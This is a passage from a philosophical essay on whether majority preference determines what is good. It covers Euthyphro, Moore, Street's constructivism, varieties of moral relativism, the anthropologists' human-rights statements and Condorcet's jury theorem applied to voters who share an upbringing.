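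*Moral Disagreement* (Tersman 2021) describes a related objection to the view that people who call an action wrong are only reporting their own disapproval. If Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says it is permissible, both reports can be true, so they don't disagree. The view that people are reporting their community's disapproval does better, because the villager and her neighbours are then making incompatible claims about the same village. But their dispute is only about how many villagers disapprove, which a survey would settle. The villager may know exactly how the survey would come out and still think that the beatings are bad.

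Finally, the thesis implies that changing people's minds changes what is good. A government with an unpopular institution could then improve the country either by reforming the institution or by using propaganda to make it popular. The thesis gives no reason to prefer reform, and propaganda would be the more efficient choice if it were cheaper.

These consequences are not absurd for some conventions, such as spelling. The correct spelling of a word is more or less the one the community accepts, so someone who writes "thru" in a formal letter is making a mistake until enough people follow her. But people can still ask whether an accepted convention is a good one. A spelling reformer can argue that "thru" would be easier to learn, which is not a claim about what people accept now.

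### Two school systems

Suppose a country has to choose between two systems of education. System A teaches children to respect their elders and put family duty first, and system B teaches them to question their elders and find their own way. Most graduates of each system come to prefer it.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| If the country runs A | 80% | 20% |
| If the country runs B | 20% | 80% |

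If the country adopts A, most people will prefer A, so A will be good for it. The same is true of B, by the same margin. Each system is best by the preferences it produces, so the country can't use the thesis to choose between them. Adding up the preferences of the two possible populations doesn't help, because each system gets 80 from the population that adopts it and 20 from the other, for a total of 100.

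Real schools are rarely this effective. The new Chinese textbooks typically won over only 8 percent of the students who would otherwise have lacked the intended view. But where opinion is closely divided, that is enough to turn a minority view into the majority view. If 48 percent would have supported a policy anyway, winning over 8 percent of the other 52 raises support to just over 52 percent.

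Graduates' opinions of their own school system are some evidence about it. If 80 percent of the people who went through a third system wished they had gone to a different kind of school, that would count against it, although the system may only have taught them to be more critical. Asking graduates can rule out some systems, but it can't rank the ones that pass.

The country could compare margins. If B persuaded 95 percent of its graduates and A only 80 percent, the country would choose B. But B may have reached 95 percent by punishing doubt, in which case the rule favors the more thorough indoctrination. The rule is also a new principle, because the thesis only covers what is good for a community given its preferences, not which preferences a community should have.

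Even if today's adults decide before the new schools have changed anyone, the result may depend on which system came first. Suppose 60 percent of them prefer A. If their own schools had resembled B, most of them might have preferred B. We would also need a reason to give people who will never attend the schools the last word over people who will. There may be a good one, since somebody has to decide and small children can't, but it wouldn't show that the adults will choose well.

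The country could instead rely on preferences that both groups of graduates would share. Presumably both would want children to learn to read, so if A teaches reading better, the country should choose A. This is sensible, but graduates of B may know that A teaches reading better and still prefer B because they care more about independence. The rule then overrides what most of them want overall. The shared preferences also depend on which systems the country considers, and some may be bad. If both systems taught contempt for the same minority, that contempt would be a shared preference.

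Hopster (2017) develops an account of moral objectivity based on agreement across standpoints instead of facts independent of everyone's attitudes, which offers a philosophical basis for looking at what different people share. That account might justify the rule, but by argument and not by majority preference. Asking the community to approve the rule wouldn't work, because graduates of A would tend to like rules that favour A, and likewise for B.

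### Plato's question

In Plato's *Euthyphro* (trans. Benjamin Jowett, Project Gutenberg, 1999), Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a farm labourer. The labourer had killed one of the family's servants in a drunken quarrel. The father tied him up, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens to ask what to do with him, but the labourer died of cold and hunger before the messenger returned. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to prosecute his father, while Euthyphro is sure that piety requires it. Socrates asks him what piety is, because he wants a standard for judging anyone's actions. Euthyphro answers that piety is what the gods love.

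Euthyphro defines the pious as what the gods love. Socrates objects that the gods quarrel, so the same act could be both pious and impious, and the two agree to consider only what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro says they love it because it is pious. But if being pious were the same as being loved by the gods, his answer would mean that they love it because they love it, which explains nothing. Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has named an attribute of piety and not its essence.

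Similarly, if system A's graduates approve of it because it teaches children to be kind and to work hard, then those features make it good, if it is good, and the approval is a response to them. Their approval might even be completely reliable, so that they preferred a system exactly when it was good. The thesis's "if and only if" would then be true, but approval still wouldn't make the system good.

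However, the argument depends on Euthyphro's answer. Someone can say without contradiction that A is good because people approve of it. The usual objection is that this makes approval arbitrary, because people can't have been responding to a goodness that didn't exist until they approved. That is not a problem for some preferences. A man who likes strawberries needn't have noticed anything good about them first, and it is natural to say that they are good for him because he likes them. The objection is more serious for schools, because the graduates think they have reasons for preferring A, and "most of us prefer it" is not usually one of them.

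### Moore's open question

A defender could make the thesis true by definition by saying that "good for a community" means "preferred by the community". G. E. Moore (1903) argues in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that no definition of this kind works, because people can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit any proposed definition of "good" are good.

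Moore's example is the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". If that definition were correct, asking whether it is good to desire to desire A would only be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A, and nobody has anything so complicated in mind. Similarly, someone who knows that 80 percent of graduates prefer system A can still wonder whether it is good, whereas someone who knows that a man is a bachelor can't wonder whether he is married.

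The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Moral Philosophy* distinguishes this from another argument Moore used, which goes back at least to the seventeenth century. If "good" just meant "preferred", telling people that what they prefer is good would only tell them that they prefer what they prefer, which would give them no reason to pursue it. Moore complains that we want teachers of ethics to tell us what is good, not how people use a word or which actions they approve of. He adds that we should be glad to know what most people think good, and that they may be right, so he leaves room for approval as evidence.

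The open question argument is weaker as an argument about what goodness is. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O even though it was. Some philosophers think goodness is likewise identical to some natural property, although the words differ in meaning, and a preference theorist could say that this property is being preferred. Moore's conclusion that goodness is a simple, indefinable quality therefore needs more support than the open question provides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* reports that philosophers largely dismissed his general view for a time, though it is now undergoing a revival.

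Still, Moore seems right that the thesis is not true by definition, so its defenders have to argue for it. Chemists could support the claim about water by showing what it explained. Preference theorists have arguments too, such as Harsanyi's against the alternatives, but showing that people prefer the thesis is not enough to support it.

### Criticism from within

A community can still use some of its values to criticise others, even though the whole set may be unable to validate itself. Suppose most graduates of A prefer A, but they also believe that teachers shouldn't lie to children, and a historian shows them that A's textbooks are full of fabrications. They now have a reason to change the textbooks, and perhaps to reconsider A, without borrowing any values from graduates of B.

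The villager who objects to the beatings can point out that her neighbours think it wrong to hurt people who can't defend themselves, and that the beatings don't make the children any more obedient. If she is right about both, she has a good argument even though 70 percent of the village still disagrees with her. Under the thesis, she can't have one, because the majority's present verdict on the beatings is final, whatever else the same people believe.

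### Rebuilding the ship at sea

A defender of preferences can reply that critics are asking for the impossible. Any argument for a value starts from some other value the speaker already holds, so if a community's values can't validate themselves, neither can the critic's. The philosopher Otto Neurath made a similar point about science in *Protocol Sentences*. He denied that scientists could begin from pure observation reports beyond doubt, and compared them to sailors "who must rebuild their ship on the open sea". They can replace a rotten plank while standing on the others, but they can't take the whole ship apart and start again.

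The reply is correct, and it refutes the demand that a community justify its values without using any, but it supports revising values rather than leaving them as they are. Like the sailors looking for rotten planks, a community has to find out which of its values are mistaken, and it can't do that by asking which values most of its members hold.

Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that real shipbuilders can replace planks one by one only in a dock, not on the open sea. Ethics may face a similar limit. People can correct one value by relying on others, but this won't help if nearly all their values are bad in ways that fit together.

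### Street's constructivism

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, raises that difficulty for realists. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Street argues that if this influence had no connection to the independent truths that realists believe in, most human values are probably wrong. Reflection couldn't correct them, because people can only test some of their values against others and the facts. She calls this sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Science is in a better position because we needn't assume that most of our starting beliefs about the world are wrong.

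Realists might answer that evolution favoured creatures who could recognise moral truths. Street replies that it is simpler to suppose that creatures who cared about their children left more descendants, whether or not it was true that they should care. She adds that her argument would work equally well with any other cause that influenced values widely enough, provided the best explanation of that influence didn't mention moral truth. Upbringing might qualify, although some teachers have probably passed on moral beliefs because there were good reasons for them.

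Street thinks that nothing was valuable until living things began to value things, so there was no independent standard for them to miss. She therefore does not conclude that people know nothing about value. Her view is the best reply to the argument that approval can't certify itself, because if value has no source outside the standpoints of valuers, approval is not defective for lacking outside certification.

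Metaethical constructivism doesn't support the thesis about majorities. On the version Street discusses, what a person has reason to do depends on which judgements would survive if her values were tested against one another and against the facts. Someone may sincerely think he has reason to treat outsiders worse, and be mistaken because the rest of his values count against it. The relevant values are each person's own. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, argues that this makes the theory a kind of relativism about individuals. The 20 percent who dislike system A are therefore not wrong just because the other 80 percent like it.

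Street even accepts a version of the claim that a value can't certify itself. Greif describes Street's example of a creature that values only its own survival. That value gives it a reason not to eat a poisonous plant, even if it doesn't know about the poison. But the value is neither correct nor incorrect, because the creature has no other values to test it against. A creature that values only its own death isn't mistaken either.

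The theory also needs a principle that valuing alone doesn't supply. Berker (2013), in *Applications in Metaethics*, considers Beth, who thinks she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chili and to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street would settle the conflict in favour of whichever judgement is more deeply Beth's own. Berker objects that this is a substantive assumption about what people ought to do, and so is the more basic claim that a judgement becomes true by withstanding scrutiny. Street replies that she is only clarifying whose reasons are in question, since a person should in an important sense be identified with her deepest values. Berker's objection seems right. It doesn't refute constructivism, but it means that even this theory rests on a principle that needs its own defence.

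If the preferences of both groups of graduates survive scrutiny, then on Street's view each group has reason to support its own system, and there is no further fact about which system is better. Greif thinks this makes it too hard to judge the past. He imagines Alex, a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets having joined. If Alex had made no factual mistakes at the time and held no strong values that counted against racism, then on this view he had no conclusive reason to stay out of the Klan, and his regret is misplaced. This is a real problem for the theory. Greif also says Alex couldn't correctly judge a future self with very different values, which seems too strong, since Alex's present values can give him a reason to avoid becoming that person.

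Greif raises a more practical problem, which is how to tell a corrected mistake from a mere change of mind. A smoker who values his health more than cigarettes may say "To hell with it!" and carry on smoking. He may be underestimating how much his health matters to him, or he may have stopped caring about it so much. The same doubt arises when a community abandons a custom. One way to reduce it is to ask whether the values people already held, together with what they had learned, counted in favour of the change. They did when the neighbours of the South Fore gave up eating the dead because of kuru. But if a country switches from A to B and its children grow up preferring B, their preference doesn't show that the country has corrected a mistake. Showing that would require finding something the graduates of A already cared about that counted against A.

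## What moral relativism does and does not imply

Suppose graduates of system A think children should defer to their elders, and graduates of system B think they shouldn't. A moral relativist can say that both groups are right. The claim that children should defer is true by one group's standards and false by the other's, and there is no further fact about which group is right. Although many people think otherwise, this doesn't imply that everyone should respect what each community wants, partly because people use the word "relativism" for several independent claims.

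### Diversity, truth and tolerance

Descriptive moral relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. Metaethical moral relativism is the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a group's standards. People also associate relativism with a norm of tolerance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes tolerance as a policy of not interfering with actions based on moral judgments one rejects, when reasoning can't settle the disagreement.

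The evidence on upbringing supports the descriptive claim for funeral customs and views of authority, but much less for unprovoked harm. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought disagreement was also limited in principle. If translators conclude that a foreign people have dozens of false beliefs about trees, they have probably mistranslated the word "tree". He argued that the same applies to moral words, so a people who seemed to disagree with us about nearly everything moral would probably be talking about something else. But moral words may be more like "amusing" than "tree", and learning that foreigners find different jokes amusing doesn't suggest that we have mistranslated the word. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci, 2021) defends realism with a related idea, that rival communities may have different concepts rather than opposite opinions.

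Even wide disagreement wouldn't establish metaethical relativism. An objectivist, who thinks moral judgments are true or false for everyone, can attribute it to ignorance, bad logic or prejudice on at least one side. Relativists need disagreements that would persist despite full information and good reasoning. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) takes an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt's study of the Hopi, who apparently did not accept as strong a ban on hurting animals as middle-class Americans did. Harman sees no ignorance or irrationality on either side. If he is right, a sceptic could still conclude that nobody knows the correct answer, and a noncognitivist could conclude that no correct answer exists.

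Relativism could also be true without moral disagreement. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman (2015) points out that every society could forbid incest by its own standards even if a society that permitted it would violate no requirement.

Metaethical relativism doesn't imply tolerance, because "people ought to be tolerant" is itself a moral judgment, and under relativism it may be true in some societies and false in others. Tilley (1998), in *The Problem for Normative Cultural Relativism*, imagines a culture whose members customarily despise their neighbours' norms and try to destroy the societies that live by them. If a culture's norms determine what is right for its members, those attacks are right. Someone who thinks everyone should be tolerant is better off as an objectivist, and can draw on Locke's or Mill's arguments.

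The philosopher David Wong has probably the best argument for a connection between relativism and tolerance. He starts from the principle that people shouldn't interfere with others unless they could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. Suppose that people have a right to free speech by one society's standards but not by those of another, which restricts its press for the good of the community. The first society can't justify interfering, because it would have to appeal to values that have no authority in the second. Relativism therefore increases the range of conduct that the principle protects. But the obligation not to interfere comes from the principle, which Wong took from Kant, who was not a relativist. The principle has no force for people who reject it.

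### The anthropologists' statement of 1947

In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing a universal declaration of human rights, its cultural organisation, UNESCO, was surveying opinion on the subject around the world. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits responded with a "Statement on Human Rights", which *American Anthropologist* published that December. He argued that supposedly universal rights embodied European and American ideas of the individual and of private property, and would end up serving imperialism.

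The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the statement as the American Anthropological Association's own declaration that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* gives a slightly different history, in which Herskovits wrote the earlier text in a personal capacity and it only later came to represent something like an official position.

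Much of Herskovits's case doesn't depend on relativism. A universalist can agree that a list of rights reflects the prejudices of the people who drafted it, and can object to imperialism more firmly than a relativist can. If the colonial powers' standards permitted empire, a consistent relativist can't say they were wrong to build one, unless doing so conflicted with the powers' own deeper principles. Herskovits wanted to protect colonised peoples and minorities, and for that he needed a principle that applied to the colonisers whether or not they accepted it.

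In 1999 the members of the American Anthropological Association voted for a very different position. Their *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* takes the UN's Universal Declaration as its baseline and commits the association to protest when any culture or society denies people, including its own members, the opportunity to realise their humanity. Local approval is therefore no longer enough to defend a practice. The association says one reason for the change was that anthropologists had become activists for vulnerable indigenous populations. Concern for such groups had earlier led Herskovits to distrust universal rights.

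The 2020 statement goes further in one respect by describing human rights as inherent in human existence, so that laws acknowledge rather than create them. It also says that their universality is rooted partly in their "contingency and contextual relativity". These claims are compatible if the rights are the same everywhere and only the ways of honouring them vary, but they are harder to reconcile if the rights themselves vary. The anthropologists' vote suggests that people can know a great deal about moral diversity without drawing a relativist conclusion, though it doesn't settle whether relativism is true.

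### The judge's standards or the agent's

If truth is relative to a group's standards, we need to know which group. In an example from Tilley, Ruth does something that her own culture's norms allow and Chen's forbid. Under agent relativism, whether the act was wrong depends on the norms of the person who acts, while under appraiser relativism it depends on the norms of the person judging it.

| | Chen says Ruth acted wrongly | Ruth says she acted rightly |
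|---|---|---|
| Agent relativism | False | True |
| Appraiser relativism | True | True |

Tilley thinks both versions are absurd if the norms are just a culture's approved habits. He imagines a people who drown every first-born child because they believe this makes plagues less frequent. One of them studies disease and finds that the drownings make no difference. Under agent relativism, her discovery has no bearing on whether the practice is right, because the norm is still in force. Neighbours who disagreed about whether a practice was moral could also settle the matter by taking a poll.

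Appraiser relativism implies that anyone who criticises a norm of her own culture is automatically mistaken. Another problem is that, on this view, someone who finds "torturing people for recreation is morally good" written on a wall can't tell whether it is true without finding out who wrote it.

Appraiser relativists also have to explain how people from different cultures can disagree. Stojanovic's *Relativism* distinguishes two accounts. Suppose Inma says that an act was wrong, and Tarek, from another culture, says that it wasn't. On a contextualist account, "wrong" works a little like "here", in that its meaning depends on who is speaking. Inma and Tarek are then making claims about different standards, so they haven't contradicted each other. On the account that philosophers of language now tend to call relativism proper, they are talking about the same claim, which is true by one set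 of standards and false by another. This makes better sense of their disagreement, but the claim they disagree about is neither true nor false until somebody specifies the standards.

### What could give a group's standards authority

The cases of the drowned children and the mistaken critic count most strongly against forms of relativism that treat moral standards as merely approved habits. The best-known relativists give more careful accounts of what the standards are and why anyone should follow them.

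Gilbert Harman bases morality on implicit agreements. In *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish translation of a 1975 article, Harman (2015) compares wrongness with size. A dog can be large compared with chihuahuas but not with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large apart from any comparison. Similarly, an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement and not another. An agreement exists when each member of a group intends, even without saying so, to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman stresses that this is mainly a claim about right and wrong themselves and not about language, just as physicists who deny absolute simultaneity are making a claim about events.

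Harman limits his argument to what he calls inner judgments, such as the judgment that someone ought not to have done something. These imply that the person has a reason to refrain, which must come from goals, desires or intentions that the speaker shares. Harman imagines a contented employee of a murder company, raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else, whose next assignment is to kill a bank manager. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that the employee ought not to do it, because our moral considerations carry no weight with him. We can still call him a criminal, send the police after him, and say it is terrible that such murders happen.

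An agreement gives standards some authority, because people who share it have committed themselves. It may also explain why most people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them. Harman argues that everyone gains from a ban on harm, but the rich and strong would have little reason to accept a demanding duty to help. But if the powerful can set the terms, the weak may be prudent to accept them without being morally bound by them, which is a weakness in his account. Harman also assumes that reason alone can't motivate anyone. A Kantian would reply that the killer has a reason to spare the bank manager and fails to recognise it.

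Jesse Prinz bases morality on sentiments. On his view, an action is right or wrong because observers feel approval or disapproval towards it, so "that was right" can be true when one person says it and "that was wrong" true when another does. He supports this with studies that link moral judgments to emotions. The studies may show how people come to make moral judgments, but many philosophers deny that feelings make those judgments true. Of the accounts discussed here, this comes closest to treating approval as the criterion of what is good. It still gives a majority no special status, since a lone dissenter's disapproval makes "that was wrong" true when she says it.

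David Velleman bases reasons for action on people's need to understand one another. To live together, people have to interpret each other quickly, which is easier if they feel and act in broadly similar ways. The ways they settle on determine what counts as a reason in their community. In a community that admires wealth, a woman's wealth is a reason to admire her, whereas in Velleman's own Greenwich Village the reason would be her scholarship. The neighbours' admiration provides the perspective from which her scholarship counts as a reason, but is not itself the reason. Similarly, "straight ahead" is the way to Washington Square only for someone facing in the right direction.

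Velleman applies his relativism to female circumcision among the Kikuyu of Kenya. In his view, Westerners can't tell a Kikuyu mother that she has reason not to have her daughter circumcised unless they can find that reason within the Kikuyu way of life. They may well find one, because the practice may conflict with other Kikuyu norms. He also allows that some ways of life are more advanced than others, if they better help people make sense of themselves and one another.

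It is unclear why being understood should matter this much. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks that a non-relativist will be suspicious of the step from acting well to acting in the ordinary way. Velleman argues that people who have to coordinate tend to settle on arrangements that benefit everyone. Two people rowing a boat with one oar each have to pull equally hard, or they will go round in circles. But the rowers need each other equally, unlike a master and a slave, who can understand each other well enough while only one of them benefits. Velleman accepts that a community's morality may be appalling by other people's standards.

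Wong restricts the possibilities more than the others do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks morality has functions, chiefly to promote cooperation and help individuals flourish, and that a morality which can't fulfil them given human nature isn't a true one. Because people are fairly self-interested, for example, any adequate morality must include some form of reciprocity, or returning good for good. People also develop as agents in families and other close relationships, so no adequate morality can require complete impartiality.

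Many moralities meet these conditions, and they often differ in how they rank the same values. Some put family and community first, while others prioritize individual freedom. Wong argues that this explains "moral ambivalence", the experience of disagreeing with someone while seeing that their view is reasonable, and becoming less sure that one's own is uniquely right.

Tilley would call a theory with a shared moral core a form of universalism. The label matters less than whether Wong can justify the limits. Stojanovic thinks the most pressing question for relativists may be what such limits rest on and whether they are relative too. A slave society can be highly cooperative, so to rule it out Wong has to rely on the requirement that individuals flourish, but people disagree about what flourishing is. Still, his account fits the evidence better than the others, since nearly all societies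 praise cooperation while their customs differ greatly. Systems A and B could both be acceptable on his view, but a system that taught children to despise a minority could fail.

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer made the related argument that goods such as medical care, public office and honour have meanings that members of a society share, and that a just distribution follows those meanings. If people understand medicine as something for the sick, selling it to the highest bidder is unjust, even if most patients have got used to paying. A caste society could be just by this test if its members really shared its understanding of rank. Walzer added that where people dispute the meanings, justice requires giving them ways to express the dispute. That protects open dissenters but does little for people at the bottom who have learned to keep quiet. In 1994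 he proposed a minimal morality common to all societies, which brings him closer to Wong.

### Standards that can condemn what a group wants

The simplest form of relativism is crude majority relativism, which holds that an act is right in a community if most members currently approve of it. Like the thesis that majority preference determines what is good, it treats the majority's preferences as their own justification. It implies that beating disobedient children is right in a village where 70 percent of people approve of it.

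A relativist who ties truth to the community's standards can avoid this. If those standards forbid hurting the defenceless except for their own good, and the beatings do the children no good, then "the beatings are wrong" is true in the village, even though 70 percent of the villagers would deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same distinction between what people think their moral code says and what its fundamental standards imply. It cites the abolition of slavery in the United States. Opponents of slavery could argue from values that Americans already held, so a relativist can count abolition as progress.

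Tilley's discovery about plagues also matters on this view. If the culture permits killing children only to prevent something worse, learning that the drownings prevent nothing shows that they were always wrong by the culture's own standards. A relativist can therefore accept that upbringing shapes what people want, that most of them may want the wrong thing, and that surveying what they want can't settle what is right.

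Deciding which standards are fundamental is often hard, though. Suppose the village also believes that parents have absolute authority over their children. Somebody then has to judge which principle is more fundamental, and if the villagers decide by majority vote, the relativist is relying on majority opinion again. She could instead look to what reasonable and well-informed villagers would accept. But if only reasonableness and information count, it is unclear why the judgment of an equally reasonable and well-informed outsider shouldn't count too.

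The problem is harder if even the village's most basic principles support the beatings. Harman could still call the practice terrible, since his relativism covers only inner judgments, but he couldn't say that the parents ought to stop. Velleman could ask whether the village's way of life helps its members understand one another, but it might do so even with the beatings. Only Wong can test the code as a whole, by asking whether children flourish under it.

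### Overlapping groups and internal critics

These theories are easiest to apply when everyone belongs to exactly one community with clear boundaries. Velleman treats this as a helpful idealisation, though he admits in a note that it is false. A person may belong to a religion that condemns abortion and a nation that accepts it. Harman mentions Antigone, who in Sophocles' play buries her brother against the king's orders. He thinks that if she accepts both her family's morality and the city's, "she was right" can be true relative to the first and "she was wrong" true relative to the second. This describes her predicament well but doesn't help her decide what to do.

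Where a community's boundary is drawn can also determine whether a whole practice is judged right or wrong. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 people in a valley approve of a custom, but 150 of the 200 who live in its northernmost village do not. Under crude majority relativism, the custom is right if the relevant community is the valley, but wrong for the villagers if it is the village. The theory does not determine which community is the relevant one, and people who care about the custom will have moral reasons for preferring one boundary to the other. Making morality relative to each individual would solve this problem, but it would mean giving up the idea that a group's standards have authority over its members.

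People who criticize their own culture are a harder test for relativism. Tilley imagines someone who peacefully resists the racial discrimination that her culture's norms require. If approved habits determine what is right, she is acting wrongly. A relativist who appeals to deeper standards can defend her when those standards count against discrimination, as they often do.

Velleman thinks that someone who says "we all admire the wrong sort of person" can justify this only by connecting it with attitudes that other members of the community hold. This describes well how people persuade each other, but a reformer can be right without persuading anyone. If her society's values were racist throughout, Velleman would have to say that she had no justification at all. Harman would let her call the institutions unjust, and Wong would let her argue that her society's moral code fails to do what moralities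 are for. Wong gives reformers the most support, because his standard doesn't depend entirely on what the people around them already accept.

### Whether ordinary people are relativists

Philosophers have often claimed that ordinary people think of morality as objective. In a common experiment, participants read about two people who disagree over a moral statement and say whether at most one of them can be correct. Researchers count "yes" as an objectivist answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many participants are objectivists by this measure, but a significant number are not.

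The answers also depend on the issue and the circumstances. People are more likely to be objectivists about robbery than about abortion, and about issues where they feel strongly or think others agree with them. In an experiment by Sarkissian and colleagues, participants gave more objectivist answers when the two people who disagreed came from the same culture than when they came from very different ones. Other researchers found that people who were competing gave more objectivist answers than people who were cooperating, and found evidence that wanting to punish someone makes people more objectivist.

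These results are weaker evidence of relativism than they may look. A participant who says that both people could be correct may be a relativist, but may also think that there is no truth about the question. Many psychology studies rely on American undergraduates, although some of the studies here used more varied samples, and researchers have replicated some of the findings. Most people are probably not consistent relativists or consistent objectivists, so neither side can claim that common sense supports it. The link with perceived agreement is a reason for caution about asking a community how binding its values are. Where everyone has had the same schooling, people will probably see more agreement and so be surer that their values are objective, whatever the merits of those values.

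Some studies have found that relativists tend to be more tolerant than objectivists. Prinz claims that accepting relativism makes people more tolerant and counts this as an advantage of the view, but a correlation doesn't show that relativism causes tolerance. People who are already open to other ways of life may find relativism more attractive.

### Choosing whose values to serve

Suppose a foreign charity runs a school in the village, and its director has to decide whether teachers may beat the children. She has heard that morality is relative and concludes that she should follow the village's standards. That follows only if her own standards already require it. Under appraiser relativism, the standards that count are those of the person judging, and the director is the one judging when she asks herself what to do. Under agent relativism, the standards that count are those of the person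 acting, who is also the director.

To reach her conclusion, she also needs the rule that people should serve the values of whichever community their actions affect. That rule applies to everyone, so a relativist can't present it as a truth binding on all societies. Harman makes a similar point in rejecting the principle that something is wrong if a group thinks it is wrong. He finds the principle implausible and doubts that it even counts as relativism, since it seems to be a universal moral principle. Critics sometimes attribute a rule of this kind to relativists to show that they contradict themselves.

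The director may still have good reasons to serve the village's values. She may know less than the parents about life there, or think it arrogant for foreigners to run the lives of other people's children. These are ordinary moral and practical reasons, and she can weigh them against the harm to the children. She could give them just as much weight if she were an objectivist.

If she decides to follow the village's values, the more careful relativists can help her work out what those are. By counting the parents who favour beating, she would learn what most of them want, but not what their principles imply. She would also need to find out what they think the beatings achieve, whether they are right, and what the dissenters and the children say. On Wong's view, she should also ask whether the village's standards allow the children to flourish, and she may have to reject some of those standards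 if they don't.

None of this settles what to do if the school serves two villages with different but equally defensible standards. Wong argues that since serious moral disagreement is inevitable, any adequate morality must value what he calls accommodation, which includes compromising with opponents, learning from them and staying on good terms. This argument relies on the universal part of his theory, that all moralities have to promote cooperation, and not on the relativist part. Accommodation might get the parents of both villages to talk, but if they still disagreed about the beatings, they would need a fair way to decide.

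## What a majority vote can and cannot establish

A vote is the obvious fair way for the parents of the two villages to decide. Suppose 60 percent vote to let teachers beat the children. The school's director could take this as evidence that beating is right, or only as a fair settlement of the dispute. She shouldn't assume it is both, because a fair election can choose a bad policy, and even an accurate opinion poll doesn't give anyone the right to act on it.

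### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best argument for treating a majority as evidence comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. He considered a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct, and made two assumptions:

- competence: each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and p is greater than ½;
- independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely another is to be right.

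For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking k voters out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem states that P rises as voters join and approaches 1.

If three independent voters are each right 55 percent of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.55³, or about 0.17, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.41. The majority is therefore right about 57 percent of the time, only slightly more often than a single voter. But the majority of 101 such voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 about 99.9 percent of the time, because in a large group the share of correct votes is almost always close to 55 percent, and therefore above half.

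If this applied to moral questions, it would be wrong to claim that adding more people with the same upbringing does nothing to repair the test. Villagers who were each only slightly more likely to be right than chance could be nearly certain of what they agreed on.

The jury theorem needs a correct answer that exists before the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that this doesn't require moral realism, since a constructivist can base the correct answer on facts that a society's members settled earlier. But people who think that majority preference makes a policy good can't appeal to the theorem. On their view the majority can't be wrong, so a larger majority is no more reliable. The voters also have to be judging whether the policy is right. A parent who votes to allow beating children because it makes her evenings quieter gives no evidence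 about whether beating them is right.

### How a shared upbringing limits the majority

A secret ballot stops villagers from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent. If they all had the same teachers, a mistake in the teaching will affect all of them.

Suppose 101 villagers vote on many moral questions. On 70 percent of the questions, their upbringing helps, and each villager is right with probability 55 percent. On the other 30 percent, it misleads them, and each is right with probability 45 percent. The majority is then right about 84 percent of the time on the first group and 16 percent on the second, or about 64 percent overall (0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 16). With enough voters, the majority is almost certain to be right on the first group and wrong on the second, so its overall reliability approaches 70 percent but never exceeds it.

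The villagers' majority vote can't be right more than 70 percent of the time because the villagers tend to be wrong about the same things. Their lower competence alone doesn't explain this limit. Each of them is right 52 percent of the time on average, and 10,001 independent voters with that record would produce a correct majority more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Cultural conditioning therefore threatens both of Condorcet's assumptions, and it is hard to defend one without giving up the other. If we consider only people who share an upbringing, and a question on which we know what that upbringing taught them, their remaining errors may well be independent. But then we have to assume that they are more often right than wrong on that question, which is what the critic doubts. If we average over all the questions people face, it is more plausible that they are usually right, but their errors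 are no longer independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

David Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that a voter could easily do worse than a coin flip. People have fairly systematic views, so if most people in a society are racist, their votes on matters involving race could be wrong nearly every time. On those matters, a larger electorate would do more harm. He adds that even a reliable choice between two options is worth little if better options were not on the ballot.

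The theorem still gives some reason to trust a majority. The 101 villagers are right 64 percent of the time as a group and 52 percent individually, so a villager with no other information should trust the majority over a neighbour picked at random. This holds only if the upbringing helps more often than it misleads. If it misled people on six questions out of ten, the majority's reliability would fall towards 40 percent as more people voted. Nobody has measured how often upbringing misleads people in any real society, and it can't be worked out from the votes.

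### Diversity and deliberation

Defenders of the majority can reply that real electorates are mixed. Suppose three large villages have different upbringings, each of which misleads people on three questions out of ten, independently of the others. Each village's majority is then right 70 percent of the time, and the probability that at least two of the three are right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78 percent. Adding a million voters with the same upbringings would not raise that figure, but adding two more villages with independent upbringings would raise it to 84 percent.

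This works only if the upbringings differ in ways that affect which mistakes people make. Three villages that use the same textbooks will share the textbooks' mistakes. The voters must also be reasonably competent, since adding voters who are much less accurate than the existing ones can make a majority less reliable.

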